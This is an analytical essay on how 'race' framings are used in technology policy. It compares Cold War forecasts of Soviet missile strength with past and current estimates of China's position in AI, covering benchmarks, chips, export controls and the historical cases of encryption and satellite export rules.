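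The overall record depends heavily on which races one counts. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks, boasted of winning 92 percent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money had backed losing candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for crypto and AI groups together in the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. Most of the groups' combined money came from crypto, so this count is a poor guide to how the AI networks did.

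Even if every candidate the groups backed had won, that would not have shown that race framings persuade voters. To test that, a campaign would have to run ads about China in some districts but not in similar ones, then ask voters in both about regulation. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the groups were choosing "kindred spirits", people who already agreed with them. A candidate chosen this way may vote against AI rules in Congress even if the race framing changed no one's mind.

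Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the same newspaper that legislators who expect the industry to spend again may be afraid of angering it. Such a legislator might cite China in public because that sounds better than admitting worry about the next election.

Londono (2026), who favors light regulation, writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress seem to want stricter AI rules. But Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A race framing can therefore stop a law that most voters want if it persuades the president and just over a third of one chamber. To stop an executive order, such as the one Trump called off in May 2026, it only has to persuade the president.

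## Whether later forecasts of Soviet strength were accurate

American intelligence agencies forecast too many Soviet ICBMs during the missile gap, but by 1963 they were forecasting too few, and they continued to do so for the rest of the decade. People often cite the missile gap without mentioning these later forecasts, as if American estimates of a rival were always too high.

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, tested these forecasts in two articles for the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He compared the numbers of Soviet long-range missiles and bombers that defense secretaries had forecast to Congress from 1962 on with what the Soviets later deployed. In most of the roughly fifty forecasts he checked, even the top of the range was too low. He concluded that the United States had underestimated Soviet launcher numbers for much longer than it had overestimated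 them. This contradicted the view of many arms control supporters that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then armed itself against the exaggeration.

Wohlstetter did not create this result by choosing public forecasts, because the secret estimates contain the same error. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, sets them against the later counts:

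| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by 1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by 1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by 1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by 1976 | 1,601 |

The last two errors might have been larger if the 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement had not frozen the number of launchers.

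The agencies' forecasts were accurate for the next year or two but too low for later years. They assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred protected missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and was deploying more than 1,000. Budget interests can't explain the error, because the Air Force, which had given the highest figures during the missile gap, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs for 1970.

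### What Wohlstetter's count left out

George Kistiakowsky, a former science adviser to President Eisenhower, disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion in The New York Review of Books in 1979. He applied a different test, whether the Soviet threat had exceeded the worst case in the estimates, and wrote that it rarely had. The ICBM forecasts of the 1960s mostly fail that test, and Kistiakowsky conceded that Americans had significantly underestimated the buildup for several years. The low forecasts may have done limited harm, though, because the Pentagon planned its forces against a "higher than expected" case, which Soviet deployments had still not exceeded in late 1966.

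Kistiakowsky's better objection was that a count of missiles and bombers leaves out defenses against missiles. In the late 1960s the agencies forecast as many as 7,000 Soviet launchers for antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviets built one system, around Moscow, and had slowed work on it by 1967. A 1972 treaty and a 1974 protocol limited each country to a single site with 100 launchers, so the later years of the forecast can't be checked. But in a February 1976 review, which Garthoff reprints, the CIA acknowledged that the estimates had overstated Soviet willingness to deploy ABMs beyond Moscow. The agencies had made both errors in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), where they saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American missile numbers and thought missile defense might become the largest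 new Soviet program.

American officials used the false alarm about ABMs to justify putting several warheads on each missile, aimed at different targets, so that some would get through. In 1969, before either country had deployed these weapons, known as MIRVs, one American agency proposed seeking a joint halt to tests. According to Kistiakowsky, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly refused. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed, but they began deploying their own MIRVs in 1975.

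According to the introduction to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had earlier overestimated them, but the later error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force. Missing half of a large force is a serious mistake, but the agencies' forecasts during the missile gap had been dozens of times too high.

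Launchers were also the measure on which the Soviets gained most. They passed the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969, and in missile launchers and long-range bombers combined in 1973. But the Americans had stopped adding launchers and were adding warheads instead. In 1980 the Americans had about 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs and the Soviets had 6,000, so a claim that the Soviet Union was ahead that year was accurate for launchers but not for warheads.

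### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s made many conservatives distrust the intelligence agencies. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let outside critics see the agencies' secret data and write a competing estimate, which his predecessor had refused to do the year before. The Los Angeles Times (1993) calls the experiment a sop to the right wing of the Republican Party, which was challenging President Ford in an election year. There were three panels, but "Team B" usually refers to the one on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

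Team B's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), made several claims that could later be checked:

- The Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235. During the SALT talks they had promised not to raise production, which may account for part of the difference.
- They would field a mobile ABM system. They never did.
- Competition from the civilian economy was not holding back Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so soon. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown at all. The CIA had made this mistake too, having put the growth at 4 to 5 percent.

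Team B also treated missing evidence as a bad sign. American intelligence had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and the panel considered this ominous. Air Force officers had reasoned the same way about missiles that nobody could find.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. He had helped negotiate the first SALT agreement, which the panel's supporters disliked, but the bomber and spending figures don't depend on his opinion. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* finds that some of the criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions, but that the panel's members came from only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct.

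Pipes defended the exercise for decades. He said Team B had addressed one question, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that later evidence had shown it did. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as one does.

This defense has some merit. Ten months before Team B reported, the CIA's own review had admitted that estimates in the 1960s failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build forces that could fight a war. But Team B went well beyond saying that the Soviets thought differently. It wrote that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly, whereas ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

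### The window of vulnerability and SALT II

Some of those who had pressed for Team B were also organizing the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group founded in November 1976 to campaign for more military spending and against the SALT process. Its best-known member was Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary who had advised Team B. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography of him, he worried from 1975 that the Soviets would build enough of their very large SS-18 missiles to destroy all the Minuteman ICBMs, which made up most of the American land-based force. He thought an American president aware of that threat would back down in a crisis, as Khrushchev had over Cuba in 1962, though he did not necessarily expect the Soviets to attack.

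People called the years in which this might be possible the "window of vulnerability". The Soviets were allowed 308 launchers for their largest missiles, and with ten warheads on each they would have 3,080 warheads to aim at 1,054 American silos. Whether that was enough depended on accuracy. A standard approximation is:

Chance that one warhead destroys a silo = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ M)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and M is the median distance by which warheads miss. In an invented example, R is 250 meters, every warhead works, and the attacker aims two at each of 1,000 silos. If M is 200 meters, about 115 silos survive. If M is 300 meters, about 380 survive. A 100-meter error in M therefore changes the estimated number of surviving missiles by a factor of more than three.

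From 1977 to 1980, U.S. intelligence agencies overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, mainly because tests in late 1977 and early 1978 had gone better than expected. Garthoff traces how their predicted date for a high threat to Minuteman changed. In one estimate they expected the threat by 1982, and in the next, between 1981 and 1985. In 1978 they moved the date up to 1980 or 1981. After correcting the accuracy figures, they changed it to the early 1990s.

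The window mattered most in the debate over SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and long-range bombers. Nitze and his allies argued that it would lock in a Soviet advantage because the United States had no missile as large as the SS-18. They were using a race framing against a limit that applied to both sides. The treaty also held the SS-18 to ten warheads, fewer than it could have carried, so rejecting the treaty could have made the silos more vulnerable, though opponents could reply that ten were already too many.

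Alarm about Soviet strength weakened support for the SALT II treaty but was not the only reason it failed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only 9 votes to 6 in November 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one. US intelligence agencies then assumed the treaty's limits no longer applied and raised their forecasts, but the Soviets built far less than the agencies expected. That shortfall is weak evidence that the treaty was unnecessary, because both governments largely kept to its terms until 1986.

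Ronald Reagan, a member of the committee, made American weakness a theme of his 1980 presidential campaign. In 1983 a commission he had appointed, led by Brent Scowcroft, pointed out that submarines and bombers would still deter an attack even if the missile silos were in danger. It recommended putting the new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, which was hard to reconcile with earlier claims about how vulnerable those silos were.

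### The 1993 review

In 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, finished eight classified reports on American nuclear weapons. Chelimsky (1993), in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, summarized them for the Senate. She testified that officials had overstated the window of vulnerability in three ways:

1. They ignored the submarines and bombers that could strike back.
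2. They used only the highest estimates of Soviet missiles' accuracy, explosive power and reliability, and discounted large uncertainties about all three.
3. They ignored the early-warning systems that would have let the United States launch its missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived.

The GAO found similar exaggeration elsewhere. The Air Force had justified the B-2 bomber by pointing to Soviet air defenses that the Soviets never deployed. Officials had also justified expensive new missiles and bombers by warning of breakthroughs in submarine detection, for which the GAO found no support. They understated how well older American weapons worked, which also strengthened the case for buying new ones. The supposedly obsolete B-52 bombers had used up only about half of their structural life.

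The Defense Department replied that old intelligence projections always differ from newer ones. Chelimsky answered that ordinary errors go in both directions, but the department's projections were "rarely if ever understated" and in most cases greatly overstated. This pattern is good evidence of bias, though not of dishonesty. The Arms Control Association points to a commercial reason for such bias. The government often hires companies to assess foreign missile defenses when those companies could win contracts to build weapons against them.

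The GAO reviewed programs from the Carter administration onward, and its data on Soviet air defenses began in 1972. Its finding therefore doesn't contradict Wohlstetter's, which covered earlier forecasts.

### How the errors changed

In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its record again, in a paper that Garthoff also reprints. It found that every estimate from 1974 through 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviets would replace old missiles and bombers with new ones. In 1975 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would replace more than 90 percent of them within ten years, but they replaced less than 60 percent. One cause was the mistake Wohlstetter had identified. Having missed the rapid buildup of the late 1960s, analysts used its pace as a guide to later deployments, but the Soviets never approached that pace again.

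These overestimates lasted thirteen years, about twice as long as the underestimates of ICBM launchers. Wohlstetter's claim that underestimates had lasted longer than overestimates was reasonable in 1974 but doesn't hold for the Cold War as a whole.

| When the agencies made the estimates | What they estimated | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | ICBM launchers | Much too high |
| 1960 | Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | Much too low: 250 forecast, 709 built |
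| 1963–1968 | ICBM launchers | Too low |
| Late 1960s | ABM launchers | Much too high |
| Early 1970s | Missile accuracy | Too low |
| 1970–1977 | Warheads | Actual number within the range |
| 1974–1986 | Pace of replacement | Too high |
| 1977–1980 | Missile accuracy | Too high |
| 1978–1985 | Warheads | Even the lowest forecast too high |

The warhead forecasts of the mid-1970s were right partly by luck. Analysts overestimated how quickly new missiles would arrive, but they also expected submarine-launched missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they did, and the two mistakes canceled out.

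The agencies did best at counting large weapons that satellites could photograph. They usually identified a new missile's main features soon after testing began, and their forecasts of launcher numbers were accurate through the 1970s, helped by the SALT limits. They were less reliable on things that photographs didn't show, even things that already existed. In 1960 they believed that the Soviet armed forces had more than 4.3 million members, while Khrushchev said 3.6 million. They checked and found that Khrushchev's figure was true, although he was bluffing about his missiles at the time.

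Later forecasts never settled what Soviet leaders intended. In December 1980 the CIA's director and the military intelligence chiefs disagreed so strongly that they issued two separate sets of conclusions in one estimate. The military intelligence chiefs wrote that Moscow was now confident the nuclear balance had shifted in its favor. The next year, Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack.

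## How forecasts of China's position in AI have turned out

At the end of 2026, the best American AI models were still three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the test. Several well-known forecasts from the previous decade had put China ahead by then, while others, which people quote less often, had put it years behind.

### Eric Schmidt's timetable

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Defense One presented this as his own prediction in the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*. But according to Military Times, Schmidt was describing the plan that the Chinese government had published that July. He also overstated the plan, which aimed for a world-leading level by 2025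 only in some technologies.

Defense One quotes Schmidt as assuming that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly". That forecast has held up well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five years after the speech, and Baidu's Ernie Bot was clearly weaker when it appeared four months later. Chinese developers then closed most of the gap in about two years. Military Times instead reported that he expected China to reach parity within those five years, a forecast that would have been wrong.

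The forecasts he based on dates from the Chinese plan were less accurate. China had no model equal to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and its best models were still behind at the end of 2025. The forecast for 2030 can't be judged yet.

Schmidt chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. He warned that China was likely to pull ahead unless the government spent more on basic research, which Trump's budget request would have cut, and made immigration easier for computer scientists, whom he wanted "working for Alphabet and Google". He didn't ask for lighter regulation. By 2020 the government had done little of what he wanted. Trump's 2019 executive order on AI came with no new money, and his travel restrictions stayed in force until 2021. Washington therefore can't have made the 2020 date wrong by taking Schmidt's advice.

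### Kai-Fu Lee's five years

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, said in September 2018 that China would take the lead in AI in five years. The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* notes that his firm, Sinovation Ventures, invested in AI startups in both countries, so he stood to gain from excitement about AI in either. He wasn't asking Washington for anything, and he wanted to avoid Cold War metaphors, comparing AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons.

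Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* divides AI into four types, which he also described in Fortune (2018). Internet AI recommends things based on what people click. Business AI learns from a company's own records. Perception AI recognizes faces, speech and objects, and autonomous AI runs cars and robots. For each type, Lee estimated the split in capability between China and the United States, both then and five years later.

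| Type of AI | China–US split in 2018 | Forecast for about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee gave no formula for these percentages, which are his own judgments, so nobody can say whether the right figure for perception AI in 2023 was 80 or 65. If the four types count equally, China's share rises from about 33 percent to 55, a narrow lead. Lee's forecasts for business AI were also inconsistent. In his book he predicted that the United States would still be well ahead after five years, but at New York University he suggested that China could pass it in as few as two, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*.

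The separate forecasts look reasonable in hindsight. By 2023 China was strong in face recognition, TikTok had shown that a Chinese company could beat American ones at recommending videos, and both countries had driverless taxis. American companies still led in business software. But none of Lee's four types really covers the chatbot, the most important AI product of 2023.

Lee's forecast went wrong because of his theory of what makes a country good at AI. According to a 2018 Fortune review of his book, he considered large amounts of data more important than brilliant engineers, and China had 800 million internet users who did much of their daily business by phone. He also expected fierce competition and state support to help China. But language models needed text from across the web, a great many chips and some new ideas, and records of phone purchases were little help. In March 2025, Lee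 estimated that China was about three months behind in some core technologies, though ahead in a few areas.

### "A done deal"

In October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had already won the AI race. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) quotes him as calling the situation "a done deal". He blamed slow innovation in the armed forces, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, and long debates about the ethics of AI. Verdict found that he had also founded a cybersecurity startup that sold to federal agencies and would benefit if the government took his warning seriously.

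Chaillan's 2021 claim that the United States had already lost to China was about the present, and later events showed it was wrong. The United States produced ChatGPT the next year, and no foreign system equaled it for years. The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) had rejected the claim within days. Some of Chaillan's other complaints may still have been fair. He described the cyber defenses of some government departments as "kindergarten level", which could be true even in a country with the best AI laboratories in the world.

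Chaillan also said that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years, a forecast nobody can check before 2036. Two other warnings from 2021 can be checked around 2031. One came from Schmidt's commission on AI. The other, mentioned by Insurance Journal (2021), came from Western intelligence assessments that forecast China would dominate AI, synthetic biology and genetics within about a decade.

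Some later forecasts can't be scored. In November 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that China was going to win the AI race, and pointed to its cheap electricity and to the rules that American states were writing. Within hours he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind". He didn't say how winning would be measured or when it would happen. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI could narrow the gap within "weeks". The gap on one index did narrow by a month between July and November, but the analysts didn't say how much narrowing they expected.

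### Forecasts that underrated China

In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs that China was years rather than months behind in large language models. They were arguing that regulation would not end America's lead, so a large gap suited their case. Their estimate was roughly right for 2023, since Chinese developers needed well over a year to match GPT-4, but it was a poor guide to later developments.

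Schmidt made a bigger mistake in May 2024, when he said that the United States was two or three years ahead. By December he had said that he was wrong and that China had caught up remarkably in six months. DeepSeek released R1 the following month. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 matched an index score that a public American model had first reached 130 days earlier. On that index, R1 was better than any American model available to the public when Schmidt made his forecast.

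Schmidt had overlooked how fast a follower can move once it knows what works. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown that September that this method worked. A month before R1, DeepSeek's previous model had been almost ten months behind, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses a related index. People who estimated the lead in 2024 from that spring's models could not have foreseen this, but they could have given a wider range.

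Estimates from interested parties were sometimes right. In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and he used the small gap to argue for lighter rules. His estimate agrees with an October 2025 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, were about three months behind on average.

People mostly overrated China's position in AI before ChatGPT, and many underrated it for two years afterward. American estimates of Soviet missiles had also been first too high and then too low, though with AI different people often made the two mistakes.

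### Why current estimates run from two months to eight

DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, and estimates over the next few months placed it two to eight months behind the best American models. The highest estimate came from the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 appeared to match American models that were two months old.

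Britain's AI Security Institute tested V4's hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and found it five months behind on short tasks. V4 lagged further in a simulated attack on a company network, scoring below an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it came out.

| Tests | How far behind V4 Pro was |
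|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the online tracker | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

CAISI's method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability and every task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

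Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty to best fit all the results, gives the five fields equal weight, and checks when American models reached the same ability as V4. V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

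The gap varied widely between tests, which an average like this doesn't show. On three mathematics competitions, V4 was never more than three points behind GPT-5.5, and on a set of hard science problems it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 74 percent to 72. But V4 scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, which requires rewriting programs in another language, and 32 percent to 71 on hacking puzzles.

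CAISI built PortBench itself and hasn't published it. Developers can train models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, so models may do better on those tests than on new problems. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 tests, found the same pattern, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. This is useful support for CAISI, because the office is not neutral. NIST, its parent agency, calls it key to efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI did, however, commit to its tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek didn't claim to have done.

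The measured lead also depends on the date, even on a single index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model on Raschka's list was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had become the first public closed model to reach that score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a speaker can report a lead of two months or three by choosing when to measure it.

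The measured gap also depends on the starting point chosen. Willison was already using the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, when the gap was 52 days (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). That day the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who ranked countries by that index that week would have called the race nearly even. Anthropic moved well ahead again when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

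Raschka acknowledges that counting only public models tends to make the lead look shorter, because companies may have reached a score earlier in private. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, wasn't public. Chinese developers may also have models they haven't released, but outsiders know little about them.

Three months is the longest the American lead could be on this index. Not all Chinese models are open-weight, and if a closed one were better than Kimi, the lead would be shorter.

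The gap remained larger in hacking. British and American officials tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The officials also tested it on 41 flaws in Chrome's software. It never took full control, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

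It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 for general ability. With different tests and a handful of models, a one-month change could easily be noise.

People can accept the same estimate of the US lead and still disagree about whether it is large. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* describes CAISI's eight-month figure as possibly a slim lead. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could set up an AI safety protocol with China only because the United States was ahead.

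### Chips, open models, robots and electricity

The United States was far ahead in computing power at the end of 2026, and China was ahead in several other things that matter for using AI widely.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Share of downloads of new open-weight models, year to August 2025 | 16% | 17% |
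| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| Electricity generated in 2024 (terawatt-hours) | About 4,400 | About 10,100 |
| Generating capacity added in 2024 (gigawatts) | About 50 | About 430 |

The computing figures come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures cover where the chips ended up, so they leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

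China's lead in open-weight models is larger than download figures indicate. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed model, while China's Kimi was 93 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download, although it was about three months behind overall.

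The number of industrial robots China installs currently reflects its manufacturing more than its AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, and China installs so many partly because it has far more factories. Robots may matter more later if AI enables them to do a wider range of work, since China already has the suppliers and customers.

AI needs electricity, and China has plenty of it while American developers wait for grid connections. But power can only partly make up for missing chips. A company with less efficient chips can use more of them if electricity is cheap, but that takes money and time. The United States also still generates almost twice as much electricity per person as China.

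Someone who said in 2018 that China would lead in AI can therefore cite robots and open models as evidence, while a critic can cite chips and the best closed models. Many Americans tell pollsters that China is ahead, and that claim is ambiguous in the same way. Schmidt's phrase about dominating "the industries" by 2030 is especially ambiguous, because a country could have the second-best models and still sell most of the world's AI products.

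### Whether export controls changed the outcome

The forecasts for 2020 and 2023 failed for reasons that had little to do with American policy. When the chip controls began in October 2022, the 2020 date had already passed and Lee's five-year forecast had eleven months left. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, so the controls did not contribute to the model that put America clearly ahead in 2023.

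The 2022 US export controls on AI chips were fairly loose at first. Nvidia designed a chip called the H800 that stayed just within the rules, and DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of them. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, after DeepSeek had obtained its supply. R1 is therefore poor evidence of whether export controls work, although many people took it to show that they can't.

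The case that controls mattered is stronger for 2025 and 2026. China ended up with about a seventh of the computing power that the United States added. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. A shortage like this affects how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, which test scores don't measure.

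Export controls don't account for all of the difference in computing power between American and Chinese companies. American companies spent far more, and would have bought most of the chips even without the controls. We can't observe what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so estimates of the controls' effect depend on assumptions about those purchases.

The chip figures show that computing power is a poor predictor of the lead. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a sevenfold advantage would give a lead of 10 to 21 months, but no test in 2026 put the best Chinese models that far behind. Chinese engineers may be unusually efficient, or extra computing power may bring smaller gains than Alexander assumed.

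Copying could also explain part of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, or training its own models on their answers. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's results fit the accusation, since the model was close to American ones overall but far behind in hacking. The results also fit other explanations, such as Moonshot caring less about hacking. If distillation is the main reason, the gap depends heavily on what American companies release, and making their models harder to copy would widen it more than tighter chip controls would.

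## Whether oversight has cost countries their lead

Companies that oppose a rule often predict that it will give the lead to a foreign rival. When they defeat the rule, that prediction goes untested. California's SB 1047, for example, never took effect, so it can't show how a strict AI safety law would have affected American developers.

Rules that did take effect are better evidence, but they aren't a representative sample. Legislators tend to soften the provisions that companies complain about most, so the rules that pass probably do less harm than the ones that fail would have done. Testing the prediction also requires an estimate of how the industry would have fared without the rule. Such estimates usually rely on comparisons with an earlier period or another country, which also differ in many other ways.

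In the best-documented American cases, the government limited exports. An export limit directly blocks or delays foreign sales, so it should be more likely to reduce market share than a safety-testing rule.

### Encryption exports

In the early 1990s, American companies needed the same kind of license to export strong encryption software as to export weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the government required this both to delay the spread of strong encryption, which hampers eavesdropping, and to see and influence what companies were developing.

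Mass-market software was usually exempt from these controls only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying values on spare computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so this method was far too slow to find the 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States.

In January 1996 a group of 13 large companies, including IBM and AT&T, forecast that the limits on encryption would cost up to 30 percent, or $60 billion, of the $200 billion in American computer sales expected in 2000. DRG (1996) posted a newspaper brief on the forecast as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* assigned the same $60 billion loss to encryption manufacturers, a far smaller industry. A Stanford University course page cites an Economic Strategy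 Institute forecast of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses between 1998 and 2002, including indirect losses such as those from weaker confidence in online shopping.

U.S. export controls on encryption gave foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere, and CCIA warned that the controls were stimulating foreign competitors. By 1999, companies outside the United States were selling about 800 encryption products. A bill before the U.S. Senate would have allowed exports as soon as equally strong foreign products were generally available. This was a sensible test, because an export limit can't keep a product from people who can buy an equivalent from someone else.

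The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry saw this as a victory. American companies still dominated operating systems, web browsers and network equipment, so the limits had not ended the country's lead in software. They probably did reduce sales, but there is no record of the computers that foreigners would otherwise have bought. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, the cost to the economy is usually only a fraction of the lost sales, because the workers and money that would have gone into those exports can produce something else.

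The most lasting damage was to security. To qualify for easier export, software also had to limit one type of key to 512 bits. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted these weak keys, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

### Satellite exports

Satellites are the industry's strongest case. After Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, the manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped investigate, and members of Congress feared that their help had improved China's missiles. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons, and the change took effect in March 1999.

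The change affected sales to allies as well as to China. Every part of a satellite, down to a simple bolt, became a munition, as Chao told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009). A German manufacturer that used a piece of American plastic film in a satellite needed the US government's permission to sell the whole satellite.

The American share of the market then fell on every measure in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study based on a Commerce Department survey:

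| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

Individual contracts support the industry's explanation. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that in 2003 the operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared the export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium, and Chinese operators stopped ordering satellites subject to the American rules. Via Satellite's *The ITAR Handicap* (2004) reports that some customers chose European manufacturers even when American bids were lower. The French company Alcatel advertised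 an "ITAR-free" satellite and doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004.

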